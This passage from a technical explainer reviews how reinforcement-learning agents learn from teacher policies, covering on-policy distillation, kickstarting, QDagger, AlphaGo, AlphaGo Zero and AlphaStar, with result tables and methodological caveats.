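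The table's one "No" is for the most common form of student-driven distillation, which language model developers call on-policy distillation. Changing a student's policy affects its average loss by changing both what the student does in each situation and which situations it gets into. The usual update accounts for only the first of these effects.

Czarnecki and colleagues prove that such an update is not the gradient of any loss. Suppose one parameter controls how often the student enters a room, and another controls what it does inside. The update to the second parameter is larger when the student enters more often, so it depends on the first parameter, but the update to the first leaves out the loss inside the room, so it doesn't depend on the second. In a gradient, these two dependences would be equal.

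This is harmless for pure imitation, at least with tabular policies. As long as the student gives every action a nonzero probability, it still converges to the teacher's policy in every state the teacher visits. If the student also learns from reward, training can cycle without converging.

Their counterexample is a game of two moves, each left or right. The first move takes the student to the left or right room. In the left room, going left loses 1 point and going right loses 2. In the right room, going left loses nothing and going right loses 3, but the teacher goes right there, and the imitation term gives the student up to 4 points for agreeing with the teacher. The student can't tell the rooms apart, so its probability of going left on the second move is the same in both.

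While the student mostly stays out of the right room, it learns to go left on the second move, which carries a lower penalty in both rooms. That makes the right room attractive. Once the student enters it more than half the time, the imitation term outweighs the penalties and pushes it towards going right. Going right carries a high penalty there, so the student returns to the left room and the cycle repeats. Researchers often lower the learning rate or stop training early, which can hide such cycles.

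The correction is to subtract the next step's imitation loss from the current step's reward. This restores the missing part of the gradient, so the student accounts for the imitation term when it chooses a room, and training converges. In the example, the student settles on going right twice, which matches its teacher but is the worst route in the game. Czarnecki and colleagues instead recommend the expected entropy-regularised version, which also converges and favours actions to which the teacher assigns high probability, but it too would follow a bad teacher.

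### Teachers that see more than their students

The teacher in that game could tell apart two rooms that looked the same to the student. *Shaking the foundations* (2021) describes what can go wrong when a student learns from recordings of a teacher that knows more.

In a simple example, a prize is behind one of two doors, and a teacher that is given its location walks straight to it. After the first step, a lamp comes into view that points to the correct door 90 per cent of the time. In recordings of the teacher, a first step to the left always means that the prize is on the left, so a student that remembers its own moves can predict the rest of the walk without the lamp. When the student plays by itself, it has to choose the first step at random. It then treats that step as evidence of where the prize is, ignores the lamp, and finds the prize half the time. The paper calls this a delusion.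 More recordings wouldn't help, and Foster and colleagues' guarantee doesn't apply, because the student can't represent a policy that depends on information only the teacher has.

*Shaking the foundations* proposes treating the student's own actions as interventions, which give it no evidence about the task except through their effects. Training then needs to include what the teacher would do after the student's moves, as student-driven distillation does. When the student steps left in the doors game, the teacher sends it back half the time. The student learns to ignore its first step and follow the lamp, and it finds the prize 90 per cent of the time.

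The problem arises only when the teacher has information hidden from the student. In the Atari experiments, teachers and students saw the same screens. The Mario planner had access to the game's internal state, but DAgger's students still learned a good deal from the planner.

Student-driven distillation can't teach a student to look for information that its teacher already has. If the lamp hung in a side corridor, the teacher would never go there or direct the student there. The student could discover that the detour was worthwhile only by being rewarded for finding the prize.

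## What changes when the student also learns from reward?

A student that also learns from reward can keep improving after matching its teacher, as long as the weight on imitating the teacher decreases during training. If that weight stays constant, the student can end up worse than the same network trained without a teacher.

### The kickstarting loss

Schmitt, Hudson and colleagues (2018), in *Kickstarting Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained students on both signals at once. They added reward to student-driven distillation, so the loss at each step is

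L = L_RL + λₖ H(p, q)

L_RL is an ordinary reinforcement learning loss, which makes actions more probable if they led to higher returns than expected. H(p, q) is the cross-entropy between teacher and student, as in the Pong example. The weight λₖ, which can change with each update k, sets the strength of the penalty for departing from the teacher.

The weight on copying the teacher, λ, should change during training, because a constant positive weight keeps the student from fully correcting its teacher's mistakes. Suppose one of two actions earns a point more than the other, but the teacher picks it only 10 per cent of the time. A student that only copies will also pick it 10 per cent of the time. If the student also learns from reward, it minimises its total loss by picking the better action 32 per cent of the time when λ is 1, 91 per cent when λ is 0.1, and 100 per cent when λ is zero.

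Early in training the compromise is worth making, because the teacher's probabilities are informative at every step while rewards may be rare. It is harder to decide when the weight should fall. Schmitt and colleagues mostly left this to population-based training. *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues, 2017) had introduced this method to adjust a network's training settings while it trains. Several students train in parallel, each with its own λ. From time to time, the algorithm compares each student with another picked at random. If the other is significantly better, the algorithm replaces the student's network and settings with copies of the other's. It also makes small random changes to the settings to keep trying new values. If students with a low λ start to score higher than the rest, the algorithm copies their low values to more of the population.

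### Thirty tasks in a 3D world

Schmitt and colleagues tested kickstarting by training a single agent on all of DMLab-30, a set of 30 tasks in a simulated 3D world that includes mazes, foraging and laser tag. The agent's overall score is the average of its scores on each task, measured as a percentage of human performance. Each task's score is capped at 100 so that superhuman reactions in a few tasks can't make up for failure in others. The teacher was a small network with 2 convolutional layers, which process the image, and the student had 15.

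| Agent | Score after 1 billion frames | Score after 10 billion frames |
|---|---|---|
| Small teacher, trained from scratch | 21.6 | 39.7 |
| Large agent, trained from scratch | 31.1 | 51.9 |
| Kickstarted, λ set by population-based training | 39.4 | 56.9 |
| Kickstarted, λ constant at 1 | 40.0 | 41.2 |
| Kickstarted, λ constant at 2 | 39.6 | 40.8 |
| Kickstarted, λ from 1 to 0 by 1 billion frames | 41.3 | 59.4 |
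| Kickstarted, λ from 1 to 0 by 2 billion frames | 40.1 | 60.8 |
| Kickstarted, λ from 1 to 0 by 4 billion frames | 39.9 | 53.1 |
| Kickstarted, λ from 2 to 0 by 1 billion frames | 40.7 | 60.5 |
| Kickstarted, λ from 2 to 0 by 2 billion frames | 40.0 | 51.5 |
| Kickstarted, λ from 2 to 0 by 4 billion frames | 39.2 | 50.3 |

After 1 billion frames, every kickstarted student was within about two points of the teacher's final score, whatever its schedule. The schedule mattered only after that. Students with a constant weight hardly improved over the next 9 billion frames and finished more than ten points below the large agent trained without a teacher. A student with one of the slowest-fading weights also finished slightly below that agent.

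Population-based training reduced λ to nearly zero after 2 billion frames, but it did not find the best schedule. One possible reason is that, as *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (2021) points out, the method is greedy. It selects whatever scores well now, which can lower performance later. Chance may also explain part of the gap. Each score is an average over the best three members of a population, with no measure of variation between repeated experiments, and 60.8 is the best score among six hand-made schedules.

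The kickstarted agent beat its teacher by 43 per cent, but most of that margin comes from its larger network, which beat the same teacher by 31 per cent when trained from scratch. The teacher mainly made learning faster. The kickstarted agent reached a score of 30 after 0.13 billion frames, compared with 0.99 billion for the agent trained from scratch. Its lead over that agent shrank from 55 per cent at half a billion frames to 10 per cent at 10 billion. These counts exclude the 10 billion frames used to train the teacher, so kickstarting reduces total training only if the teacher already exists or can serve several students.

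### Learning from several experts

The gain was larger when Schmitt and colleagues gave the student a separate expert teacher for each task. The student then scored 73.8. It passed 50 after 0.85 billion frames, about a tenth as many as the agent trained from scratch needed.

As a control, Schmitt and colleagues trained the same network on the experts' probabilities alone, without reward. Kickstarting beat this pure distillation by a significant margin, and the gap widened during training. This supports the claim that reward helped this student on these tasks. Schmitt and colleagues conclude more broadly that a student must learn from reward to outperform its teacher, but the Atari students that beat their teachers without any reward contradict this.

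Two of the tasks show what distillation and reward each contributed. In one version of laser tag, the agent has to find and tag a single opponent in a random maze. Encounters are so rare that even the expert trained only on this task failed to learn it. Another expert learned the version with three opponents, where rewards come more often. The kickstarted student mastered both versions. Population-based training quickly cut the weight on the one-opponent expert to zero, and the student carried over what it had learned from the three-opponent version. Pure distillation would have trained the student to play the one-opponent version as badly as its expert did.

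The other task involves memory. An agent has to find a goal in a random maze several times, starting from a different place each time, while the maze and the goal stay fixed. An agent that doesn't remember the maze can't score more than 300. The agent trained from scratch on all 30 tasks never got past this limit, but the expert and the student both did. The student learned to remember the maze even though the loss compares only actions and doesn't constrain what the student stores in its internal memory. The teacher receives the same observations as the student throughout the episode, so its choices after a restart depend on what the student saw before, and the student has to remember this too in order to predict them.

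Matching a teacher's actions can therefore give a student an internal ability that it never observes directly. Reward may have helped, since the student was rewarded for reaching the goal, but it was not enough by itself, because the agent trained from scratch received the same reward and did not develop the memory. The result doesn't show whether the student's memory works the same way as the teacher's.

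### Proximal Policy Distillation

Schmitt and colleagues' main comparison changed both network size and training method, while Spigler's experiments varied them separately. He tested reward-free versions of teacher-driven and student-driven distillation, along with Proximal Policy Distillation, which adds reward to the student-driven version. It is based on Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that uses each batch of experience for several updates and limits how far those updates can move the policy. Proximal Policy Distillation adds a constant-weight penalty for KL divergence from the teacher.

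On the 11 Atari games, reward made little difference. Students a quarter of the teacher's size, the same size and 7.5 times its size averaged 97, 108 and 110 per cent of the teacher's score when trained with reward. These averages were one to three percentage points higher than with student-driven distillation without reward. On four tasks that involve controlling simulated bodies, all the methods averaged 99 or 100 per cent.

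The differences were larger on four games from Procgen, a benchmark whose levels are generated by a program. Teachers and students trained on the same 200 levels, and Spigler tested them on those levels and on new ones. The table gives the students' scores as percentages of the teacher's score on the same levels.

| Student's size relative to teacher | Levels | Teacher-driven, no reward | Student-driven, no reward | Proximal Policy Distillation |
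|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.23 times | Training | 62 | 71 | 81 |
| 0.23 times | New | 72 | 78 | 93 |
| Same | Training | 76 | 79 | 88 |
| Same | New | 84 | 88 | 103 |
| 7.35 times | Training | 86 | 86 | 95 |
| 7.35 times | New | 91 | 96 | 104 |

Every kind of student did better relative to its teacher on new levels than on the training levels. The teachers' own average fell from 7.07 to 5.07 points on new levels, so some of their skill was probably specific to their training levels, and the students seem to have picked up less of it. Reward can't explain this pattern, because the reward-free students show it too. But reward may explain why students trained with it that were at least as large as their teachers matched them on new levels, while the reward-free students fell short. The matching students scored 103 and 104 per cent of their teachers' results, but both uncertainty ranges include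 100, so they did not clearly surpass their teachers.

One large failure doesn't show in the averages. On new levels of the game Miner, the smallest students scored about a third of their teacher's 4.57 points, and adding reward did little to close the gap (1.49 with reward, 1.46 without).

The methods compared also differ in more than their use of reward. Proximal Policy Distillation went through each batch of experience four times, while the other methods used each batch once, and it collected longer stretches of play between updates. Spigler attributes the method's advantage to both the reuse of experience and the reward, and the Procgen results can't show how much each contributed.

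His experiment with damaged teachers is better evidence for the effect of reward. Students of the damaged Atari teachers reached 64 per cent of the original scores when they also learned from reward, compared with at most 46 per cent when they only copied. On new Procgen levels, the damaged teachers scored 65 per cent, the students that only copied scored 63 and 64, and the students with reward scored 71. Reuse of experience probably doesn't explain these gains, because training repeatedly on a bad teacher's choices should make a student copy its mistakes more closely.

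Even so, only a small part of what the students learned came from reward. Spigler also trained large networks on reward alone, using PPO, and on the same four Atari games they reached 38 per cent of the undamaged teachers' scores. Student-driven distillation reached 113 per cent without reward and 116 per cent with it.

### Weaning a student off its teacher

In *Reincarnating Reinforcement Learning*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) wanted to use an existing agent (the teacher) to start training a new agent (the student) of a different design, then phase out the teacher. Their students included DQNs, for which phasing out the teacher is harder.

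A DQN outputs estimated returns, but distillation compares only the probabilities computed from them, so a student can copy its teacher well even if its own estimates are wrong. Reinforcement learning depends on accurate estimates because it updates each one using the reward and the student's own estimate for the next state. Agarwal and colleagues suspect this kind of inconsistency is why students got worse when the teacher was withdrawn.

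The drop appeared in an experiment on ten Atari games. The teacher was a DQN trained for 400 million frames. The students trained for 10 million frames, and the teacher's influence ended after 6 million. Kickstarted students then lost performance and did not surpass the teacher. The drop was severe when each update used only the next reward before relying on the student's estimate of later rewards, but the students recovered quickly when each update used the next three rewards.

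Agarwal and colleagues' own method, QDagger, first trains the student on the last million decisions the teacher recorded, using both the distillation loss and the reinforcement learning loss. The student then plays for itself, and the weight of the distillation loss depends on how far it is behind:

λ = max(1 − student's return / teacher's return, 0)

A student that earns 60 per cent of its teacher's return has a weight of 0.4. The weight is zero while the student matches the teacher, and always zero after 6 million frames. QDagger was the only method in the comparison to surpass the teacher within 10 million frames, and it did so in 75 per cent of the runs.

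In a further test, a larger network with a better learning algorithm learned from a DQN teacher with three versions of the loss. With distillation alone, the student performed about as well as its teacher. With a constant mix of distillation and reward, it did better than the teacher but soon levelled off. When the weight on distillation faded during training, the student did much better than with either of the other losses and was still improving at the end. Since the network and the teacher were the same each time, this test is stronger evidence for the benefit of learning from reward than Schmitt and colleagues' comparison of a large student with a small teacher.

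A student's advantage over an agent trained from scratch does not always last. When Agarwal and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid to run, the student that started from a teacher was ahead for the first 10 million steps, but the agent trained from scratch then caught up. In a simulator for steering balloons through the stratosphere, however, no agent trained from scratch matched the teacher, which had trained for 40 days. A student with a memory surpassed the teacher after 10 to 12 hours of training. Training the teacher for longer gave an even better result.

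A teacher can also affect its student after the teacher's weight has reached zero. Agarwal and colleagues trained students from two teachers with similar scores but different training histories, and the students did not perform equally well. *ZPD Teaching Strategies for Deep Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations* (Seita, Chan and colleagues, 2019) found that the highest-scoring teacher is often not the best one to learn from. In that study, students learned from reward on a mixture of their own experience and a teacher's, taken from various stages of the teacher's training. Always using the teacher's best stage gave the highest final score in only one of nine Atari games. In Breakout, fully trained teachers often got stuck hitting the ball in the same pattern without reaching the last bricks, so much of their experience may have been of little use to a beginner. The ranking is tentative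 because there were only two runs per game.

### Following only the useful advice

A fading weight reduces the influence of all the teacher's advice, good and bad. Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026) point out in *When to Follow the Teacher* that adding a reward term doesn't change which of the teacher's actions the distillation term reinforces. They work with language models, where a strong teacher may take a first step toward a solution that it can finish but the student can't. Copying that step lowers the student's chance of success. They also construct an example in which adding reward to distillation doesn't guarantee any improvement. In the two-room game described earlier, adding reward could even keep training from converging.

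This method weights each of the teacher's actions by its advantage, the change in the student's chance of success if it took that action and then continued on its own. An action with a negative advantage becomes less probable, even if the teacher gives it a high probability. *TADPO* (2026) uses a similar filter in off-road driving, where the student learns from the teacher's drives only when their reward is higher than the student's estimated reward.

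Other developers decide in advance when the student needs help. In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021), each new generation of agents learned from the previous one through a distillation loss, which had a weight of 4 for the first 4 billion steps and zero afterwards. The loss also skipped steps on which the agent had just been rewarded, because its purpose was to help agents find rewards. *SG-OPD* (2026) also phases out help for language models, adding some of the teacher's correct solutions only early in training. But a lasting penalty can be useful too. AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft agent, kept a penalty for departing from a policy that imitated human players.

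### Is reward needed to surpass a teacher?

A student can make small gains over its teacher without learning from reward. Spigler's largest Atari students beat their teachers without it, and adding reward raised their average by only one percentage point. But pure distillation trains a student just to agree with its teacher, so any such gain is a side effect. The loss doesn't distinguish improvements from other departures from the teacher, and a student that copies its teacher more closely has less room to improve by luck.

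Reward shows which departures from the teacher's behavior are good and which are bad. It matters most where the teacher makes systematic mistakes, as with the damaged networks and the laser-tag expert, and where a more capable student has time to keep learning. In Agarwal and colleagues' three-way test, only the student with reward and a fading weight was still improving at the end. This is good evidence that reward helps a student get far beyond its teacher, but it comes from a few kinds of agents and doesn't rule out a reward-free method that could do the same.

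A student that far surpasses its teacher in this way may no longer resemble it much. In Schmitt and colleagues' most successful schedule, the weight on imitating the teacher was zero for the last 8 billion of the 10 billion frames. They measured the student's score at the end of training, but not how closely its choices still resembled the teacher's.

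## What did imitation and reinforcement learning each contribute to AlphaGo and AlphaStar?

Imitation gave both programs a competent start and a wide range of plausible moves. Reinforcement learning then raised AlphaStar from the level of a good amateur to the top league of StarCraft II. Reinforcement learning contributed less to the first AlphaGo because the finished program used it only through the network that evaluated positions.

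DeepMind trained AlphaGo and AlphaStar first to imitate human games and then by reinforcement learning in games against versions of themselves. Developers of reasoning models often follow the same order. Because the networks imitated people in the first stage, that stage can't show what happens when a network copies a system that reinforcement learning has already optimised. AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Zero, is better evidence of this, because its network learned by copying the results of a search.

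### From human moves to self-play

Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, first used behaviour cloning, training a network to predict the moves of strong human players. The training data was about 29 million positions from 160,000 games on an online Go server. A typical Go position has about 250 legal moves, and on new positions the network picked the human's move 57.0 per cent of the time. When it received only the board and the recent moves, without hand-designed features, it did so 55.7 per cent of the time. The best earlier result was 44.4 per cent.

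When these networks played without search, small gains in accuracy made a large difference to playing strength. One with 57.0 per cent accuracy won 69 per cent of its games against one with 55.4 per cent. Inside the full program, however, the more accurate network won only 5 per cent of the time, because it took more than ten times as long to evaluate a position and the search could examine far fewer of them.

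Next, a copy of the imitation network played against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself. Its only reward was +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. This stage took one day and about 1.3 million games, compared with three weeks for imitation. The self-play network then beat the imitation network in more than 80 per cent of games. Both had the same design, so the whole difference came from the extra training. Without search, the self-play network also won 85 per cent of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program, which ran 100,000 simulations per move. The best earlier network trained only by imitation had won 11 per cent of its games against Pachi.

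AlphaGo also needed a value network, which estimates who will win from a given position. When Silver and colleagues trained one on the human games, it memorised their results, because successive positions differ by a single stone but share the same result. Its error was 0.19 on the training games and 0.37 on new ones. The team therefore generated over 30 million new games and took one position from each. The imitation network played the opening moves, which kept the positions varied, and after one random move the self-play network finished the game. With this data, the error was 0.226 on training positions and 0.234 on new ones.

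### Why the weaker player worked better in search

AlphaGo chooses moves by Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations through many simulations. At each position in the tree, a simulation follows the move with the highest value of

Q + u, where u ∝ P / (1 + N)

Q is the average result of earlier simulations that followed this move, N is the number of those simulations, and P is the probability the policy network gives the move. When a simulation reaches a new position, the program averages the value network's evaluation with the result of playing the game out using a fast, crude policy, also trained on human moves. It then updates Q and N for each move along the path. When its time runs out, it plays the move with the most visits.

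Either policy network could supply P, the prior move probabilities in AlphaGo's search. The self-play network was a much stronger player, but AlphaGo performed better with the imitation network. Silver and colleagues write that this is "presumably because humans select a diverse beam of promising moves", while reinforcement learning optimises for the single best one.

The formula shows why this would matter. Suppose two moves have the same average result so far. If the policy network gives them probabilities of 40 and 10 per cent, the search turns to the second move after about three visits to the first. If it gives them 90 and 1 per cent, the search takes about 90 visits to turn to the second. A confident network can therefore keep a good move out of the search for a long time. This explanation is plausible, but flattening the self-play network's probabilities would test it more directly.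 The value network showed the opposite pattern and worked better when trained on the self-play network's games than on the imitation network's.

A policy's win rate depends mostly on its preferred moves, while the search also uses the probabilities it assigns to other moves. This matters for distillation because two networks could play equally well and still differ in how useful they are to a larger system.

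Elo ratings of partial versions of AlphaGo give a rough idea of what each component contributed. A lead of 230 Elo points corresponds to winning 79 per cent of games.

| Version of AlphaGo on one machine | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Complete program | 2,890 |
| Without the value network | 2,416 |
| Without fast play-outs | 2,177 |
| With a simple pattern-based model as the policy | 2,077 |
| Imitation network alone, without search | 1,517 |

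Replacing the imitation network lowered AlphaGo's rating by 813 points, the largest loss from any single change. Removing the value network, the only component that came from reinforcement learning, lowered it by 474. These losses show that imitation remained important in the finished program, though they don't measure each component's contribution exactly, because the functions of the value network and the play-outs overlap. The finished program, running on a larger set of machines, beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015.

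### AlphaGo Zero's search as a teacher

AlphaGo Zero started from random weights and used no human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, gave it a single network with two outputs, the move probabilities p and an estimate v of the game's result. In each position of a self-play game, the program runs a search of 1,600 simulations guided by this network. The number of visits to each move determines a new set of probabilities, π, which usually favours much stronger moves than p does. The program plays a move drawn from π. When the game ends, it records the result z as +1 or −1 and trains the network to reduce

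(z − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term corrects the estimate of the result, and the last is a small penalty on large weights θ. The middle term is the cross-entropy H(π, p), the loss used in policy distillation. Here the search is the teacher and the network is the student.

Suppose the network gives three moves probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 per cent, but the search visits them 320, 1,120 and 160 times. The training targets are each move's share of the visits, or 20, 70 and 10 per cent. Training moves the network's probabilities towards these targets, so the next search starts from better probabilities and can produce better targets.

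Ordinary policy distillation uses a fixed teacher. In AlphaGo Zero, the teacher is a search that uses the student network, so it improves as the student does, which is why DeepMind (2017) describes the program as becoming "its own teacher". To keep a bad update from spoiling the training data, DeepMind used a new network for self-play only if it won more than 55 per cent of 400 test games against the current best. The program also mixed random noise into the network's move probabilities at the start of each search, so that the search might still try moves the network considered very unlikely.

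The reward affects the policy only indirectly. Game results train the value estimate, which influences the moves the search visits, and the policy learns to copy those visits. The search also chooses the moves in the training games, so this is a kind of teacher-driven distillation, with the search as teacher and the policy as student. But because the policy guides the search, these games are unlikely to leave it as unprepared as recordings of an unrelated expert could for positions it reaches on its own.

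After three days and 4.9 million games of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. A larger network trained for 40 days reached an Elo rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 without search, when it played whichever move had the highest probability.

This student was therefore far weaker than the program it was copied from. If the Elo formula holds over such a wide gap, the student would win about one game in 200,000 against that program. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the network, because the rated program searched for five seconds per move, while the searches that produced the training targets took about 0.4 seconds. Still, a search can work through the details of a position, and a single pass through a network may be too short a calculation to do the same.

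The network had still learned enough to be rated, without search, only 89 Elo points below the AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui, which searched with 176 graphics processors. Another experiment in the same paper shows that some of this strength came from a better network design. Silver and colleagues trained four new networks on the last 2 million games of a completed run, using the same loss, which is close to ordinary distillation from a finished teacher. When they tested each network inside the search, replacing the older type of layers with a newer one added over 600 Elo points. Combining the policy and value networks into one added about 600 more, so students trained on the same data from the same teacher can differ greatly in strength.

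### Predicting human moves and winning

As a control, Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design as AlphaGo Zero's on human games. It predicted 60.4 per cent of the moves on the Go server and 54.3 per cent of those in a set of professional games. AlphaGo Zero's networks predicted fewer of the professional moves, 49.0 per cent for the smaller one and 51.3 per cent for the larger. But with search, the smaller version of AlphaGo Zero was beating the human-trained player within its first 24 hours of training.

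The self-taught network predicted the winners of the professional games better than the control did, with an error of 0.177 compared with 0.207. (One sentence in the author manuscript has this reversed, which contradicts the figures reported there.) By this measure it evaluated positions better, but it matched the professionals' moves less often. Agreement with human moves was a useful guide to strength among AlphaGo's imitation networks, but it would rank these two networks in the wrong order.

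The best evidence that human data holds a program back is AlphaGo Master, but it is inconclusive. Master used nearly the same algorithm as AlphaGo Zero but started from a network trained on human games. It reached a rating of 4,858 and lost a match to AlphaGo Zero by 89 games to 11. However, Master also kept the hand-designed features and play-outs of the older AlphaGo, which may explain the loss instead. Its human start didn't limit it to human strength, since it had beaten top professionals 60–0 online.

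### AlphaStar's human replays

In StarCraft II, players gather resources, build armies and fight over a map they can only partly see. A game lasts about ten minutes and involves thousands of actions, with roughly 10²⁶ possible actions at each step. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues) first trained networks to imitate human play, using 971,000 replays from the top 22 per cent of players. Each of the game's three races had its own network, because the races have different units and need different strategies.

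Each network also received a summary of the human's strategy in that game, which listed the first 20 buildings and units the player made and the units, buildings and upgrades that appeared over the whole game. This let the network learn what a player with a particular plan tends to do, instead of blending many plans together. The researchers could later make an agent attempt a certain strategy by giving it the matching summary. During training, they left the summary out 10 per cent of the time so that the network also learned to play without one. Finally, they fine-tuned the networks on 16,000 games won by players with ratings above 6,200.

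On the game's official online matchmaking system, the imitation agents had an average rating of 3,699, above 84 per cent of ranked players, even though they had never received a reward. But the replays they learned from came from players rated above 3,500, so the agents were near the bottom of that range, and about 2,500 points below the players in the fine-tuning data. Compounding errors, which badly hurt performance in the racing and Mario experiments, may be part of the reason.

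### Keeping the agent close to human play

Reinforcement learning then rewarded the agents for winning and penalised them for losing. The result of a game is a poor guide for discovering new strategies in StarCraft. As Vinyals and colleagues explain, an agent that has learned to fight with ground units will do worse at first if it builds air units, because it doesn't yet know how to use them. Random exploration is very unlikely to produce the thousands of suitable actions needed to win with air units.

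The researchers used human data in three ways to deal with this. Each agent started from the imitation network's weights. In some games, it received extra reward for following a strategy taken from a human replay. Throughout training, it was also penalized for KL divergence from the imitation policy. This penalty resembles kickstarting, but its weight did not fade, and the teacher had learned by imitating human players rather than from reward.

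Vinyals and colleagues measured the effect of each use of human data in a simplified setting, with one map, one race and 10 billion training steps.

| Training | Elo rating in tests |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning without human data | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 1,020 |
| The same, with the penalty for leaving the imitation policy | 1,400 |
| The same, with strategy summaries as well | 1,540 |

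On this scale, a bot that never acts is rated 0, and the game's built-in "very easy" bot is rated 418. The agent trained without human data was therefore worse than a bot meant for beginners. More training might have helped it, but AlphaGo Zero succeeded without human data. A likely reason for the difference is that AlphaGo Zero could use the exact rules of Go to look ahead, which gave it a better training target for every move. AlphaStar had no search and depended much more on the results of whole games.

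The table also shows that a good starting point was not enough. Reinforcement learning added only 84 points when the agent was free to move away from human play, while the lasting penalty added another 380. With all three uses of human data, the agent scored 604 points above the imitation agent, equivalent to winning about 97 per cent of games. Most of that gain required both reward and continued imitation, so it makes little sense to credit either one alone.

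In Schmitt and colleagues' 3D tasks, a constant penalty limited the student's performance. AlphaStar's results don't contradict this, because they compare a lasting penalty only with no penalty, and a fading one might have done better still. AlphaStar's penalty also had a different purpose, which was to preserve a variety of strategies that the agent would otherwise have abandoned.

The human influence was still visible in the final agents. AlphaStar could select units anywhere on the map more flexibly than people can, but it did not seem to exploit this advantage. Vinyals and colleagues attribute this behavior to the human data.

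### The league

An agent that plays only against its current self can go round in circles, because strategy A may beat B, and B may beat C, while C beats A. AlphaStar therefore trained in a league, a growing collection of current agents and frozen copies of earlier ones. The league had three kinds of learners:

- Main agents, one for each race, played against themselves and the rest of the league. These were the agents that DeepMind later tested against people.
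- Main exploiters looked for weaknesses in the current main agents, which then had to learn to defend against them.
- League exploiters looked for strategies that no player in the league could beat.

Main agents played half their games against opponents selected from the league by difficulty. In the simplest version of the rule, an opponent's chance of selection is proportional to how often it beats the agent, so the agent stops meeting opponents it always beats. If the agent wins 90, 50 and 20 per cent of its games against three opponents, it meets them in 7, 36 and 57 per cent of the games selected this way. Another 35 per cent of a main agent's games were ordinary self-play, and the rest were mostly against past exploiters and old opponents it could no longer beat.

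Exploiters didn't have to be good all-round players. Main exploiters went back to the imitation network's weights each time a copy of them joined the league, and league exploiters sometimes did. They could then develop a new attack from ordinary human play instead of refining the last one. Imitation provided variety here, much as it did in AlphaGo's search.

In the simplified setting, main agents alone reached 1,540 Elo points. Adding main exploiters raised their rating to 1,693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. Elo ratings can hide forgetting, the problem that the league was meant to solve. Plain self-play scored 1,519, nearly the same as the mixture of self-play and selected opponents, but its lowest win rate against any of its past versions averaged 46 per cent, compared with 71 per cent for the mixture.

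The full league trained for 44 days and created almost 900 players. The final agents were rated between 5,835 and 6,275, depending on the race, which placed them at Grandmaster level and above 99.8 per cent of ranked players. According to DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), no AI had previously reached the top league of a widely popular esport without restrictions on the game. AlphaStar played its rated games under anonymous accounts, so its opponents had little chance to study it. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings don't directly measure how exploitable AlphaStar would be in repeated play. Researchers have since found ways to beat otherwise superhuman Go programs.

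### Learning from replays without playing

*AlphaStar Unplugged* (Mathieu, Ozair and colleagues, 2023) tested how much more an agent could learn from human replays without playing any games during training. Each agent trained on about 1.4 million games, again from the top 22 per cent of players, and learned to play all three races. Some agents only imitated the players, while others used offline reinforcement learning, which also takes account of who won the recorded games. In the actor-critic version, a network first learns to predict the winner from each position. Training then makes a recorded action more probable if the position after it was better than expected, and less probable if it was worse.

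| Agent | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaStar imitation agent, one network for all races | 1,171 |
| New imitation agent | 1,380 |
| New imitation agent, fine-tuned on top players' wins | 1,485 |
| AlphaStar imitation agents, one per race, fine-tuned | 1,545 |
| Offline actor-critic | 1,548 |
| Offline actor-critic with reweighted updates | 1,563 |
| Imitation with search during play | 1,578 |
| AlphaStar's final agents | 2,968 |

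The three best new agents won at least 90 per cent of their games against the all-race version of AlphaStar's imitation agent. This overstates the benefit of offline reinforcement learning, because more than half of the improvement came from better imitation. The fine-tuned imitation agent was only 63 to 93 points behind the three agents that used game results. AlphaStar's fine-tuned imitation agents were about as good, although each had the advantage of specialising in one race.

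All of these agents were far weaker than the final AlphaStar, which had played against the league. Its lead can't be attributed only to league play, because its training also used several orders of magnitude more computing power. But recorded wins and losses were clearly a poor substitute for that training. Mathieu and colleagues also tried several other standard offline methods, and none did better than imitation. The agents they trained with offline Q-learning, a method related to the DQN, won no games against a built-in bot.

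Imitating stronger players did not always produce a stronger agent. An agent that imitated all the replays won 84 per cent of its games against the built-in bot. One that imitated only games from players rated above 6,000 won 65 per cent, and one that imitated only the winners of those games won 51 per cent. Each filter improved the average quality of the play but left far fewer games to learn from. The best agent, which was trained on all the replays and then fine-tuned on the top players' wins, won 89 per cent. Each figure comes from a single trained agent, but the differences are large.

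Mathieu and colleagues also found a limit of AlphaGo Zero's method when they applied it to the replays. When they trained a network to copy the results of a search, as AlphaGo Zero does, its policy soon collapsed to a few actions with overestimated values. Search did help during play when it was guided by a network that only imitated people. But when they trained a new network on that search's choices and searched with the new network, the result was worse than either the first search or the new network playing without search.

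They think the search chose actions that were rare or absent in the replays, for which the value estimates were too high. Copying these choices into the network led the next search further from the data. AlphaGo Zero's search could make the same mistake, but the program then played the move in a real game, and a loss would correct the estimate. An agent trained only on replays got no such correction.

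## Can one transformer match the many expert agents it imitates?

A single transformer can come close to matching its experts on the tasks in its training data. The best recent models average about 95 per cent of the experts' scores in some domains. On new tasks, a transformer usually needs demonstrations or further training, and even then the results are uneven.

Early multi-game students each copied at most 13 Atari teachers. Later transformers cover dozens or hundreds of tasks. Most learn by behaviour cloning, although researchers often call this distillation.

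### Turning play into a sequence

A transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, reads a sequence of tokens and predicts the next one. It can use any earlier token that fits into its fixed-length context window. To train a transformer as an agent, researchers have to write all the agent's observations and actions as one sequence.

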